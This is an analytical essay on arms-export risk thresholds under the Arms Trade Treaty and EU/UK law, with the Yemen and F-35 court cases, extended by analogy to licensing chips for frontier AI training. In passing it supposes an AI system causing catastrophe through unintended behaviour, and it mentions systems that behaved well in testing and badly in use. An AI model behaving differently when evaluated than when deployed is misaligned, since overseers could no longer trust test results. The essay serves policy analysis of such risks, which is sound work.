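# Arms-export risk standards and low-probability catastrophic harm

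## What an arms-export test decides, and why catastrophic risk is a hard case

An arms-export licence is a government's permission to send weapons, or goods with a military use, to a buyer abroad. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), in force since December 2014, requires its member countries to assess certain risks before they license an export, and to refuse if the risk is serious enough. The European Union and the United Kingdom have similar rules. The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026) reports that EU member states issued more than 31,000 arms export licences in 2024, worth nearly €316 billion, and that 118 countries belong to the ATT.

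Each set of rules has a threshold, the probability or strength of evidence at which officials must refuse an export. In the EU and the UK, it is a "clear risk" that the goods might be used in a serious violation of human rights law or international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). In the treaty, it is an "overriding" risk. Officials apply these thresholds to bombs, rifles and armoured vehicles. It is much less obvious how they would apply to a harm that is very unlikely but enormous. The leading example of such a harm involves the chips that companies buy to train the most capable AI systems.

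### How a licence application works

A UK company that wants to sell body armour or radar parts abroad applies online to the Export Control Joint Unit, which brings together staff from the trade, foreign and defence ministries. The company has to state who will use the goods and for what, and attach technical specifications detailed enough for the unit's experts to tell whether the goods are on a control list. Whether it needs a licence depends on the nature of the goods, the destination, the end use and the kind of trading activity, according to the unit's *Export licensing statistics*. Goods that are on no list can still need a licence under a catch-all control, which applies when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden end use, such as a chemical weapons programme.

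Officials then check the technical rating of the goods, run intelligence checks and send the file to the advisory departments. The foreign ministry looks at the end user and at conditions in the destination country, drawing on campaign groups, credible press reports and its own embassies. The defence ministry considers whether anyone might turn the goods against British or allied forces. Both look at diversion, where the goods end up with someone other than the stated user. Failing any one of the eight published criteria is enough for a refusal. If an adviser recommends refusing, the departments meet to discuss it. The trade secretary makes the decision, and a disappointed applicant can appeal.

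In 2025 the UK government made 15,010 decisions on standard individual export licences, which cover a single exporter and specified goods. It issued 10,414 and refused 501, according to its *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most of the rest needed no licence or stopped partway. Counting the equivalent licences for brokering and transhipment, there were 508 refusals, a rate of 3.6%. Of these, 437 cited diversion and only 35 cited the risk of internal repression or of a serious violation of humanitarian law, though one refusal can cite several grounds. Exporters who expect a refusal may never apply, so the count probably understates what the humanitarian test prevents. Still, officials apply the test thousands of times a year, with a target of finishing 70% of cases in 20 working days, and rarely refuse a licence because of it.

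A state can approve an export, refuse it, or license it with conditions. A mitigating measure is a safeguard that lowers a risk before the state decides, such as a certificate in which the buyer describes the intended use, a promise not to pass the goods on, or an agreement to let the exporting country check on them after delivery. The value of these measures depends on whether anyone checks that they are followed. The UK's 383 compliance checks in 2025 led to 66 warning letters, but they examined how exporters used their licences, which is much easier to inspect than what a foreign army does with a shipment.

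Procedures differ in other countries. Decisions commonly take sixty to ninety days, and sensitive cases can take six months or more, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), a non-binding collection of national practice. Civil servants usually do the assessment, though politicians often make the decision.

### The two layers of the Arms Trade Treaty

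The treaty has a layer of outright bans and, beneath it, a layer of risk assessment.

Article 6 bans a state from authorizing a transfer that would break a UN Security Council arms embargo or the state's own obligations under other treaties. Article 6(3) also bans a transfer if the state "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes. When a ban applies, the state must not authorize the transfer, whatever the diplomatic or commercial case for it, and even if mitigating measures are available. The bans also cover imports, transit and brokering.

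Much therefore depends on what it means to "know" something about the future. Most of the states that answered a questionnaire from the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation accept some form of constructive knowledge, which covers what a government ought to have found out as well as what it actually knew. Other participants in the discussions insisted on actual knowledge. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the wider view that a state should deny the transfer when it has "substantial grounds to believe" that the recipient would use the weapons for the listed crimes. Beijer (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that the treaty's text leaves each state to decide what level of awareness counts as knowledge and how much certainty "would be used" implies.

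Article 7 applies to every export that Article 6 does not forbid, and it has three steps. First, the exporting state assesses the potential that the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and that they "could be used to" commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, or an offence under the conventions on terrorism and organized crime. It then considers measures to mitigate the risks. If an overriding risk of any of these harms still remains, the state must refuse the export.

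The word "contribute" allows governments to consider an export's benefits in the assessment. Beijer observes that older national and regional criteria tended to list only reasons for refusing an export, although most exporting governments were quietly considering reasons for approving it as well. He welcomes the treaty's wording as more honest. The wording also gives a government that wants to approve a sale benefits to weigh against the risks.

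No international body rules on individual cases. Exporting states wanted to interpret the text themselves and keep the political responsibility for doing so, and importing states did not want outsiders questioning their choice of weapons. When Beijer wrote, eight of the world's 25 largest arms exporters, including the United States and Russia, were outside the treaty.

### Four quantities that a test can measure

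People who argue about whether an export is "too risky" often mean different things by the phrase. The judgment can depend on at least four quantities, and an export can score high on one and low on another.

The treaty expresses the probability of harm with the phrases "would be used" in Article 6(3) and the weaker "could be used" in Article 7(1), and neither article gives it as a number.

Severity is how bad the harm would be, including its scale and whether it is reversible. The treaty only counts violations that are serious. The working group's guide treats a breach of humanitarian law as serious when it breaks a rule protecting important values and has grave consequences for the victim. The treaty does not distinguish between serious violations by how severe they are. Unlawfully killing twelve people or twelve thousand is a serious violation either way, and the treaty applies the same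 standard, "overriding" risk, to both. A state could interpret "overriding" as a sliding scale that depends on severity, but the treaty does not spell one out.

The strength of the evidence is easy to confuse with probability. Two officials might each estimate a 10% risk, one from the records of a hundred airstrikes and the other by guessing, but the first has stronger evidence for the estimate. In practice, states study the recipient's past and present behaviour and project it forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that they don't need proof beyond reasonable doubt of past crimes, though they must seek out information.

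Causal contribution is how much the export itself has to do with the harm. The treaty uses the word "facilitate", which states interpret differently. Some ask whether the arms make a significant contribution to a violation; some also count weapons whose mere presence frightens people and so makes abuses easier. A narrower measure is the export's added risk, p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the probability of the harm if the licence is granted and p₀ is the probability if it is refused. If the buyer can soon get the same weapon elsewhere, the added risk may be close to zero even when p₁ is high.

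### Bombs for an air force, chips for a laboratory

Consider two applications. The figures in both are illustrations, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

In the first, an air force with a documented record of unlawful strikes orders guided bombs. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it will use them in further unlawful strikes, killing 300 civilians. In the second, an AI company orders a large batch of chips for a frontier training run, the training of a model at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the resulting system brings about a civilization-scale harm, one that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently end its control over its future. (Published estimates of that danger are too far apart to supply a real figure.)

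*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms, and compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity on which models train and run. General performance improves fairly predictably as developers apply more compute. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, and large-scale work often takes thousands of specialized chips in a single cluster. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and a small number of firms dominate several key steps in making them. For frontier models, chips are therefore the input that customs officers could most plausibly stop. Controlling them would not control all dangerous AI, since some specialized systems do impressive things with far less compute.

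Applying the ATT's test to an AI company's chip order, or to a chipmaker's own decision about whom to supply, is an analogy. The treaty covers conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, and their ammunition and parts, but not data-centre chips. It also binds states, and applies to companies only through the national laws that implement it. National licensing covers a broader range of goods. The UK already assesses listed dual-use goods, which have both civil and military applications, against the same eight criteria as weapons.

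Here are the two orders side by side, taking the worst version of the second harm, the death of all eight billion people:

| | Bombs | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (illustrative) | 40% | 0.1% |
| Severity (illustrative) | 300 deaths | 8 billion deaths |
| Expected deaths (probability × severity) | 120 | 8 million |
| Evidence | A record of past strikes by the same air force | Arguments and experiments, with no past catastrophe to study |
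| Causal contribution | Direct: the bombs do the killing | Indirect: the chips are one input among several |

An official who looked only at probability would worry about the bombs and approve the chips, because in ordinary English a 0.1% chance is neither a clear risk nor an overriding one. If the official instead multiplied probability by severity, the chips would be about 67,000 times worse than the bombs. The chance of catastrophe would have to fall to roughly 1.5 in 100 million for the two to be equal.

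That second result should make a licensing office uneasy too. Someone can construct a scenario linking almost any advanced technology to the end of civilization, so if a probability of one in ten million is enough to compel a refusal, very little high-technology trade could continue. The inputs are also much less certain than the multiplication suggests. Investigators can check the 40% against what the air force did last year, but the 0.1% might be a hundred times too high, or a good deal too low. The usual method of projecting a recipient's past conduct forward helps very little here, because no AI company has caused a harm of this kind, and a clean record is only mild reassurance about something that could happen just once.

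Article 7's list also fits catastrophic AI risk poorly. Most of its items are violations or offences, which require someone to break the law, such as an air force that bombs a market. But a catastrophe from a frontier model might follow from an engineering mistake, or from a system behaving in ways nobody at the company intended. Only the potential to "undermine peace and security" is broad enough to cover such an accident, and the drafters were thinking about weapons.

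In both cases, the harm might occur even if the export were refused. The air force may have other suppliers. The AI company may have other chips, and its competitors may be training similar models regardless of this order. Suppose a refusal would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.09%. The export then adds a risk of one in ten thousand, a tenth of the original 0.1%, but that still means 800,000 expected deaths.

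How probable must a civilization-scale harm be before a state has a duty to refuse the export? What should the state do when nobody can say how probable the harm is?

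## Clear risk: the European and British standard

The EU's rules on arms exports are in Common Position 2008/944/CFSP, a foreign-policy decision that binds every member state. It contains eight criteria for judging licence applications, the second of which covers human rights and the law of armed conflict. The present wording of Criterion Two comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025). Member states must deny a licence if there is "a clear risk" that the goods "might be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of international humanitarian law". A parallel clause covers internal repression, serious gender-based violence, serious violence against women or children, and other serious violations of human rights. A weaker duty applies when UN, EU or Council of Europe bodies have established that serious human rights violations took place in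 a country. Member states must then show "special caution and vigilance" about exports there, but they may still approve them.

The British equivalent is criterion 2(c). In the 2014 version, the government undertakes to refuse an export licence whenever there is "a clear risk that the items might be used" in a serious violation of humanitarian law. The Court of Appeal quoted this version in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019). The government has since reissued its criteria and kept the clear-risk test.

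The older European text covered only goods used "in the commission of" a violation of humanitarian law. Adding "facilitate" extends the test to equipment that helps someone else do the harm, such as radios and the armoured vehicles that carry soldiers to a village.

### What "clear" measures

Criterion Two applies when there is a clear risk that the goods *might* be used unlawfully. According to paragraph 2.7 of the Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), a handbook for licensing officials, the combination of "clear risk" and "might" "requires a lower burden of evidence" than a clear risk that the goods *will* be used for internal repression. The handbook doesn't give a numerical threshold for either.

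"Clear" could mean high, so that officials must refuse when misuse is fairly likely. It could also mean evident, so that they must refuse when they have good evidence that misuse is a real possibility. The two officials who both estimate a 10% risk, one from records and the other by guessing, should make the same decision if "clear" means high, but may reach different decisions if it means evident. If "might" calls for a chance of at least 5%, for example, only the official with the records can be nearly certain that the true figure is above 5%.

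The wording favours reading "clear" as "evident", since it makes more sense to require good evidence that something might happen than a high probability that it might. The handbook also refers to a burden of evidence and instructs officials to base their analysis on the "available evidence" about the recipient's history and present circumstances.

Whether a risk is "clear" must also depend partly on its probability. Even if statisticians established beyond doubt that one helmet in a million ends up with a war criminal, no licensing office would call that a clear risk. The best reading is probably that officials need solid evidence of a more than trivial chance of harm, though nobody has said how much more than trivial it must be.

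In practice, British officials mixed up how often violations happen with how good the evidence is. In February 2016 an internal submission summarised the Foreign Office's view of arms sales to Saudi Arabia as "there is a risk here, that risk is not 'clear'". One reason was about frequency, as only a very small percentage of the airstrikes had raised concern. Another was about evidence, as officials could not clearly discern a pattern.

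Judges and officials also sometimes write "will" where the standard says "might". The handbook does so in paragraph 2.14, on clear risk. The English summary of the Dutch Supreme Court's ruling on fighter-jet parts (2025) also refers to "a clear risk that the goods to be exported will be used" unlawfully. The British judges sometimes wrote "real risk" instead of "clear risk". These variations probably changed no result, but replacing "might" with "will" matters because, by the Council's own account, "will" requires more evidence.

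The choice of reading matters for catastrophic harm. If "clear" means high, a 0.1% chance of disaster is not a clear risk, however well it has been measured. If "clear" means evident, a small chance could qualify, provided the evidence is solid and "might" sets a low enough bar. But a danger that experts put at 20% from theoretical arguments could then fail to qualify. Harms that are both improbable and poorly understood are unlikely to meet the test under either reading.

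### The neighbouring criteria

The other criteria use different combinations of words, which suggests that the drafters were choosing among strengths of test.

| Criterion | Feared harm | Wording | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Serious violations and repression | "clear risk" that the goods "might be used" | Refuse |
| Three | Conflict inside the destination country | Goods that "would provoke or prolong armed conflicts" | Refuse |
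| Four | Aggression against another country | "clear risk" that the recipient "would use" the goods aggressively | Refuse |
| Seven | Diversion to someone else | Risk that the goods "might be diverted" | Consider a list of factors |

Criterion Three doesn't mention risk. Read literally, it applies only when officials predict that the goods would provoke, prolong or aggravate a conflict, which is a higher threshold than a clear risk that they might. Criterion Four keeps "clear risk" but replaces "might" with "would". Officials must also consider the "likelihood" of armed conflict and of uses other than legitimate defence, so probability matters under this criterion. Criterion Seven doesn't require the risk to be clear, but it also doesn't explicitly require officials to refuse the export. They must consider factors such as the recipient's export controls, the danger of reverse engineering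 and the chance that terrorists get hold of the goods.

Criterion Four's test for aggressive war has more demanding wording than the test for a single serious violation, even though a war between two countries can kill hundreds of thousands of people. Comparing the criteria therefore does not reveal a threshold that falls as the possible harm gets worse. The reason for the stricter wording may be practical, since almost any weapon *might* be used aggressively, and a test built on "might" could stop states from arming for their own defence.

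A state also cannot relax the threshold because a sale is valuable. Article 10 of the Common Position, which the 2025 amendment left unchanged, allows governments to take account of their economic, social, commercial and industrial interests, but these "shall not affect the application of the above criteria". The Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, lets officials weigh an export's contribution to peace and security against its risks. Article 10 rules out openly weighing profit against risk, but it can't do much to stop a government that badly wants a sale from persuading itself that the risk isn't clear.

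### Record, intentions and capacity

Paragraph 2.14 of the Council of the European Union's handbook covers how to judge the risk of violations of humanitarian law. Officials should look into three things:

- the recipient's past and present record of respect for that law
- its intentions, as expressed in formal commitments
- its capacity to use the goods lawfully and keep them from being diverted

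More specific questions follow. Has the country ratified the statute of the International Criminal Court? Does it train its officers in the law of war, and do legal advisers work with the armed forces? Could an independent judiciary try soldiers who break the law? Do weapons go missing from its stockpiles?

Isolated violations "are not necessarily indicative" of a country's attitude and may not justify a refusal by themselves. A pattern of violations, or a failure to punish them, should cause "serious concern". Officials should also give weight to recent change in either direction. A new government or an outside investigation may justify a more favourable view, but a long period since the last well-known abuse is not on its own a reliable sign that the risk has gone.

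The Council describes this guidance as best practice "rather than … a set of instructions", and member states may interpret the criteria for themselves. Courts in Britain and the Netherlands have nevertheless had to decide how much freedom this leaves ministers.

### Yemen and the empty column

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen. The UK kept licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, challenged this in court. The High Court dismissed the claim in July 2017. Two years later the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on one ground.

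The government had detailed published reports of unlawful strikes from a UN panel, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The Ministry of Defence also kept its own database of allegations, called the Tracker, which listed 251 incidents by January 2017. Its analysts could see coalition flight reports and sensitive imagery that were unavailable to campaigners.

The Tracker originally had a column headed "IHL breach?", for breaches of international humanitarian law, but nobody ever filled it in. The ministry had expected to reach conclusions about individual allegations, soon decided that it couldn't, and dropped the heading in about July 2016. No document records the decision or the reasons for it.

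Ministers also changed what they told Parliament. On 12 February 2016 a Foreign Office minister wrote that the government had "assessed that there has not been a breach" by the coalition. Twelve days later, the government answered that it had "not assessed that there has been a breach". The second statement would be true even without any assessment, and it turned out that none had been made.

The government's lawyers replied that an exporting state is not a court. They argued that the test concerns the future, and that officials could judge it from Britain's close contacts with the Saudi military, the training Britain had offered and the assurances it had received. They said it was often impossible to tell whether a particular strike had been lawful without knowing what the coalition knew when it chose the target.

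The judges agreed that the exercise was predictive, that some incidents could never be resolved, and that courts owe ministers considerable respect on such questions. CAAT had to show that the process was irrational, which is deliberately hard to prove, and it succeeded. The judges held that whether there was a historic pattern of breaches was "a question which required to be faced". They found that it could have been answered for many of the incidents, and that at least "the attempt had to be made".

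Perhaps their most important reason concerned the assurances. Training and promises lower the risk only if they work, and a government cannot know whether they worked unless it assesses whether later strikes were unlawful. CAAT pointed to two strikes that came after Britain had offered training. One hit a hospital at Abs in August 2016 and killed 19 civilians. The other hit a funeral in Sana'a that October and, according to the UN, killed 132 people.

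CAAT won the argument about how officials must reason, but the court left the government to decide whether there was a clear risk. It told the trade secretary to take the decisions again, and said that even a finding of past violations would not settle what to conclude about the future. In July 2020 the trade secretary, Liz Truss, told Parliament that the possible violations were isolated incidents, and licensing resumed.

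### F-35 parts for Israel

The Netherlands has a regional hub for F-35 fighter-jet parts. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders explain in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* that an open-ended general licence issued in 2016 let the hub send parts to Israel without a separate licence for each delivery. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's military response in Gaza, the trade minister reviewed the licence and left it in place. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued. They lost in December 2023, but on 12 February 2024 the appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of humanitarian law, and ordered the state to stop the exports.

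That order left little room for weighing benefits, because even an urgent, lawful use for the parts did not remove the clear risk of an unlawful one. In a letter published that April by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the government explained that it could not simply resume deliveries to help Israel defend itself against attack. If a wider regional war broke out, the state could in principle grant a new, conditional licence.

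The government appealed, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on 3 October 2025. It held that the Arms Trade Treaty and the Common Position encourage states to reassess an existing licence when circumstances change, but don't require it. The court's own legal adviser had concluded that they do require it. But ministers who choose to reassess must apply the clear-risk test and stop the exports if they find a clear risk. In a letter three days later, the government accepted that wider foreign-policy interests could play no part (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

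The Supreme Court also held that the appeal court should not have decided for itself that the risk was clear, because that assessment belongs to the minister. It gave the minister six weeks to reassess the risk. The export ban stayed in force in the meantime, and the claimants could challenge the new decision in court.

Under this ruling, a state has a strict duty to refuse when deciding whether to grant a licence, but if a danger emerges afterwards, it can avoid the test by not reviewing the licence. This gap matters most for open-ended licences and for technologies whose dangers become apparent only after delivery.

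The reassessment came on 14 November 2025, about a month into a shaky ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. In their letter, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025) series, ministers wrote that a month was too short to judge firmly whether the ceasefire would last. They kept Israel off the list of permitted destinations and promised another review within six months.

PAX, one of the claimants, welcomed this in *Crucial victory* as official recognition that a clear risk remained, but the ministers' letter contains no explicit finding of one. An opposition member of parliament asked to see the reasoning criterion by criterion. The government answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD)* (2025) that it had applied the regular Common Position test, but it declined to publish the assessment because it contained information that could harm relations with other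 countries.

Taken at face value, the letter shows that ministers maintained a refusal because they could not yet tell whether the danger had passed. That looks like a limited precedent for refusing under uncertainty. The ministers had two years of war to study and a ban already in place, and they were unsure whether a known danger had ended, which is easier to judge than whether an unfamiliar one exists.

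The reassessment also did not cover parts that go from the Netherlands to other countries in the F-35 programme and may end up in Israeli jets. According to the same answers, nobody can tell at the time of export which air force will receive a given part, and a finished aircraft may take several years to reach its user. Dutch officials therefore assess the country that receives the parts from the Netherlands. A test based on the recipient's conduct cannot be applied if a long supply chain makes the recipient impossible to identify. The UK made its own exception for F-35 parts when it suspended some licences for Israel.

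### A harm that has never happened

The arguments in both cases were about what past conduct showed. Officials had hundreds of reported airstrikes in Yemen to examine, and the British government lost because it would not say whether they had broken international humanitarian law. An official assessing an AI company's order for chips has no earlier catastrophe to examine.

A clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare events. Suppose that developers had completed 100 frontier training runs without a catastrophe, and that every run carried the same independent chance of one. If that chance were 3%, the probability of no catastrophe in 100 runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record would therefore rule out a risk above about 3% per run, but not a smaller one. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. The actual evidence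 is weaker still, because frontier systems keep getting more capable, which makes earlier runs a poor sample of the next one.

The advice about isolated incidents and patterns fits catastrophic harm even less well. It makes sense for an air force, because repeated bad strikes suggest a policy, while a single one may be an accident. But licensing authorities can't wait for a second incident before refusing the next licence if the first could be a civilization-scale harm.

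Officials could still look at intentions and capacity. An AI company can publish safety commitments, and experts can examine its security and testing. Capacity may well be a better guide to the risk of an accident than intentions are. But in its reasoning about Saudi assurances, the Court of Appeal said that officials need to check promises and training against what happened afterwards, and nobody can check in this way whether a safeguard prevents a catastrophe that has never occurred. The nearest substitute is a record of smaller failures, such as stolen model files or systems that behaved well in testing and badly in use. How well those failures predict a catastrophe is disputed.

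Defenders of the clear-risk standard can fairly reply that officials were always meant to look ahead as well as back. In paragraph 2.7, the Council of the European Union tells them to consider trends and future events, such as forthcoming elections, that "might reasonably be expected to precipitate conditions" for repression. The Council also tells them to ask whether a government might suddenly collapse. Paragraph 2.9 goes further and extends the inquiry to equipment with no record of use in repression. Officials should ask whether anyone, in the recipient state or elsewhere, has used the equipment this way, and if not, "what is the possibility of it being used in the future?"

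This reply works well for a new perpetrator. Elections have led to crackdowns in many countries, so an official can estimate the risk of a crackdown in a country that hasn't had one yet. The reply works less well for a new kind of harm, because the official has no other countries to compare. The question in paragraph 2.9 covers new kinds of harm, but the handbook gives no method for answering it.

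The phrase "clear risk" can cover harms beyond the Criterion Two list. In answers to the Tweede Kamer in 2025, the Dutch government said that it refuses exports of strategic goods of any type, to any destination, when there is a clear risk that they could contribute to undesirable end use, such as violations of humanitarian law. A government could count catastrophic AI risk as undesirable under the existing wording, but it would still have to explain what made the risk clear.

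One provision of the Common Position, Article 5, makes ignorance a reason to refuse a licence. States may grant licences "only on the basis of reliable prior knowledge of end use", so an exporter who can't say who will use the goods, and for what, should not get one. This helps against front companies and false paperwork. But an AI company could state its end use truthfully and in full, including which model it plans to train and which building will house the chips, and still not know what the trained model will do.

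## Overriding risk: the Arms Trade Treaty standard

An "overriding" risk, unlike a "clear" one, must override something else, and the Arms Trade Treaty does not say what. The phrase "overriding risk" had no settled meaning in international law when states adopted it, and they have disagreed about it ever since.

### How "substantial" became "overriding"

*Art.7 Export and Export Assessment* (Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of the Oxford commentary on the treaty, traces the wording through three years of drafts. At the first preparatory talks, in July 2010, states proposed refusing exports that carried a "substantial" or a "clear" risk. According to the official summary, some criteria would require officials to assess "the degree of risk and the extent of its impact". States also noted that the level of risk would "closely relate to the parameter in question", presumably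 meaning the type of harm. At least some delegations, then, thought that severity should matter and that different harms might need different thresholds, but the treaty contains no such scale.

The chair's draft of July 2011 required a state to refuse an export if there was a "substantial risk" that the arms would do any of eight things, from being used to violate humanitarian law to seriously impairing the recipient country's development. It had no general test that weighed those risks against the benefits of a sale.

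A draft of the treaty dated 3 July 2012 set two levels of presumption against authorizing an export. An "overriding presumption against authorization" applied if there was a substantial risk that the arms "will" be used in a serious violation of international law. For other consequences, such as organized crime, the presumption was only "strong". In that draft, "overriding" described the strength of the case for refusing. By 26 July the text applied the word to the risk instead, and the duty to refuse became harder to trigger because states had to refuse only if they found an "overriding risk".

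Several states tried to bring back "substantial" or a similar word. According to Casey-Maslen and colleagues, at least one influential state, which they do not name, resisted because it wanted to be able to arm governments under pressure, and in some cases armed groups, despite a risk of misuse. The July conference ended without a treaty. Efforts to remove "overriding" continued throughout the final conference in March 2013 but failed.

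The July 2012 draft applied the overriding-risk test only to violations of humanitarian and human rights law and to terrorist offences. The final text applies it to "any of the negative consequences in paragraph 1", which include undermining peace and security. This change is important for accidents because, under the earlier draft, a catastrophe that involved no such violation or offence could never have triggered the duty to refuse.

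### Substantial, probable or outweighing

When New Zealand ratified the treaty, it declared that "overriding risk" requires it to decline any export that carries a substantial risk of one of the listed harms. Canada's Export and Import Permits Act sets the same standard. It forbids the minister to issue an arms export permit if, after considering mitigating measures, the minister finds a substantial risk of such a harm. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019) reports the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that reading "overriding" as "clear" or "substantial" fits the treaty's purpose of reducing human suffering. On this reading, officials assess how great the risk is, and the benefits of the sale cannot justify a substantial one.

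Switzerland and Liechtenstein chose something closer to a number. Each declared that "overriding risk" encompasses a duty to refuse an export whenever a listed harm is more likely than not, even after mitigation. Neither country said that it may approve every export below that level of risk, though people often take the declarations to mean that the threshold is 50%.

The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, used a similar test for two years. The Biden administration's 2023 arms transfer policy ruled out a transfer if the recipient would more likely than not use the arms for genocide, war crimes or other listed violations. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a return to his 2018 policy, which bars a transfer outright only when the government has actual knowledge that the arms will be used for such crimes.

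The remaining reading treats the decision as a balance between the export's harms and benefits. In Amnesty International's version, which Casey-Maslen and colleagues quote, the exporting state must show "in a clear and identifiable way" that the export would contribute to peace and security. It must also show that the possible harms are not "so grave and likely as to override that positive contribution". This test considers both the severity and the probability of harm.

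Casey-Maslen and colleagues think the text points towards a balance. The dictionary defines "overriding" as more important than any other considerations, and the French and Spanish versions of the treaty use words that mean "predominant". Their main argument is that Article 7 tells states to assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security, which would be unnecessary if the answer could never affect the decision. This is a good argument, but it isn't conclusive, because the drafters may have wanted states to ask the question so that they would notice when the answer was "no". The commentators also call the language ambiguous and accept that if enough states treat some level of risk as an absolute bar, that could become the authoritative interpretation.

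There is some sign of this happening. When the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation asked governments what "overriding risk" meant to them, their answers included "substantial risk", "clear risk", "high" potential, "very likely" and "more likely than not". Some defined it as a risk they could not mitigate sufficiently, or at all. None of the definitions in the group's 2024 summary mentions weighing the risk against a benefit. However, governments may describe a stricter policy in a questionnaire than they apply to a valuable order.

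The Harvard clinic also favours defining an overriding risk as one that mitigation cannot substantially reduce. This shifts the argument to what counts as effective mitigation. Because training a foreign army takes years while a shipment takes weeks, Casey-Maslen and colleagues advise officials to be cautious about counting the benefits of training programmes before they appear.

The clinic goes further and argues that, since peace and security include human welfare, an export with a clear risk of serious violations could hardly contribute to them, so there would be nothing to balance. That doesn't seem to follow, because a militia can save a town from massacre and also shoot its prisoners.

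Recent discussions among the treaty's members have not settled the matter. The 2024 guide expressly leaves the interpretation open. At a meeting in Geneva in March 2026, the chair of the EU's arms-export group compared the EU's "clear risk" standard with the treaty's "overriding risk" standard. According to Karczmarz (2026), in *Risk Assessment in the EU*, "clear risk" is broader and may require less evidence. Yet most of the governments that had told the working group they read the two phrases as broadly equivalent were from the EU. If Karczmarz is right, an EU state could comply with the treaty while breaking the EU's stricter rule.

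The *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) from the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, written for that August's conference of member states, recommended more discussion of Articles 6 and 7 but proposed no definition of "overriding risk". It corrected a flowchart on gender-based violence in which officials decided whether a risk was overriding before they considered mitigation. The treaty puts mitigation first. Control Arms (2026), a campaign group, wants the treaty's planned five-year strategy to identify provisions whose meaning needs clarifying. "Overriding risk" is an obvious candidate. States have until 2027 to adopt the strategy.

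### Three exports, three answers

The choice of reading changes real decisions. Suppose that a government receives three applications, again with invented figures.

An army fighting an insurgency wants rifles and armoured vehicles. There is a 30% chance that it will use them in war crimes, killing 300 civilians. The weapons would also improve security along a border and save about 20 lives.

In a hypothetical case, a people facing genocide wants anti-tank missiles. If it gets them, there is a 60% chance that some of its fighters will use them in serious violations, killing 500 people. But the missiles would also reduce the chance that the attackers murder 100,000 people from 50% to 30%.

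The third application is the AI company's chip order from the earlier comparison with bombs. The order carries a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people. The model built with these chips would help to protect hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks, saving an expected 10,000 lives. For simplicity, this example assumes that the treaty covers chips, that this sort of harm counts and that a refusal would remove the whole danger.

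| Export | Substantial risk | More likely than not (as a 50% threshold) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms for the army | Probably refuse | License | Refuse: 90 expected deaths against 20 lives saved |
| Missiles for people facing genocide | Refuse | Refuse | License: 300 expected deaths against 20,000 lives saved |
| Chips for the AI company | License, if "substantial" refers only to probability | License | Refuse: 8 million expected deaths against 10,000 lives saved |

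The two tests based on probability would deny weapons to people who may be about to be exterminated, and would approve the chips. The balancing test would approve the weapons and deny the chips. These results alone do not show that only a balancing test can respond to an improbable catastrophe.

That conclusion is too strong, because the balance combines two separate ideas. A more severe harm can justify refusal at a lower probability, and a large enough benefit can justify a sale even when harm is likely. The chips case depends only on the first idea.

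A state could therefore keep the "substantial risk" test, ignore the benefits of the sale and still refuse the chips. It would have to count a 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths as a substantial risk. Engineers and insurers often use "risk" in this way, to cover how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The 2010 summary's reference to the extent of the impact gives this interpretation some support in the drafting history, and New Zealand's declaration doesn't exclude it. A state that used the "more likely than not" test would need some other ground for refusing, because 0.1% is below 50% however severe the harm.

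Weighing risks against benefits also does not guarantee that the state will refuse the chips. If the company's government argues that the model will deter a war with a hostile rival, and puts the benefit at 10 million lives instead of 10,000, the balance favours the export. Nobody can check either the 10 million or the 0.1%, so the result depends largely on whose guess the official prefers.

The genocide case depends on the other idea, that a benefit can excuse a likely violation. Andrew Clapham, who co-wrote the Oxford chapter, has warned that such reasoning comes close to claiming that the end justifies the means, and that it "flies in the face of the theory and practice of human rights". Human rights protect each individual. Rescuing other people does not compensate a prisoner whom the militia tortures with the help of foreign weapons, and the state that sent the weapons has helped the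 torturer.

A defender of balancing can answer that refusing the missiles would leave far more people to have their rights violated. The state would contribute to some crimes by supplying the missiles and fail to prevent others by refusing. Ethicists have long disputed whether that difference matters enough to let 20,000 people die, and the treaty's wording doesn't resolve the dispute. Article 6(3) does limit balancing, because it bans knowingly arming war criminals, however great the benefit. On the Red Cross's wider view of knowledge, a 60% chance of war crimes might be enough to trigger that ban.

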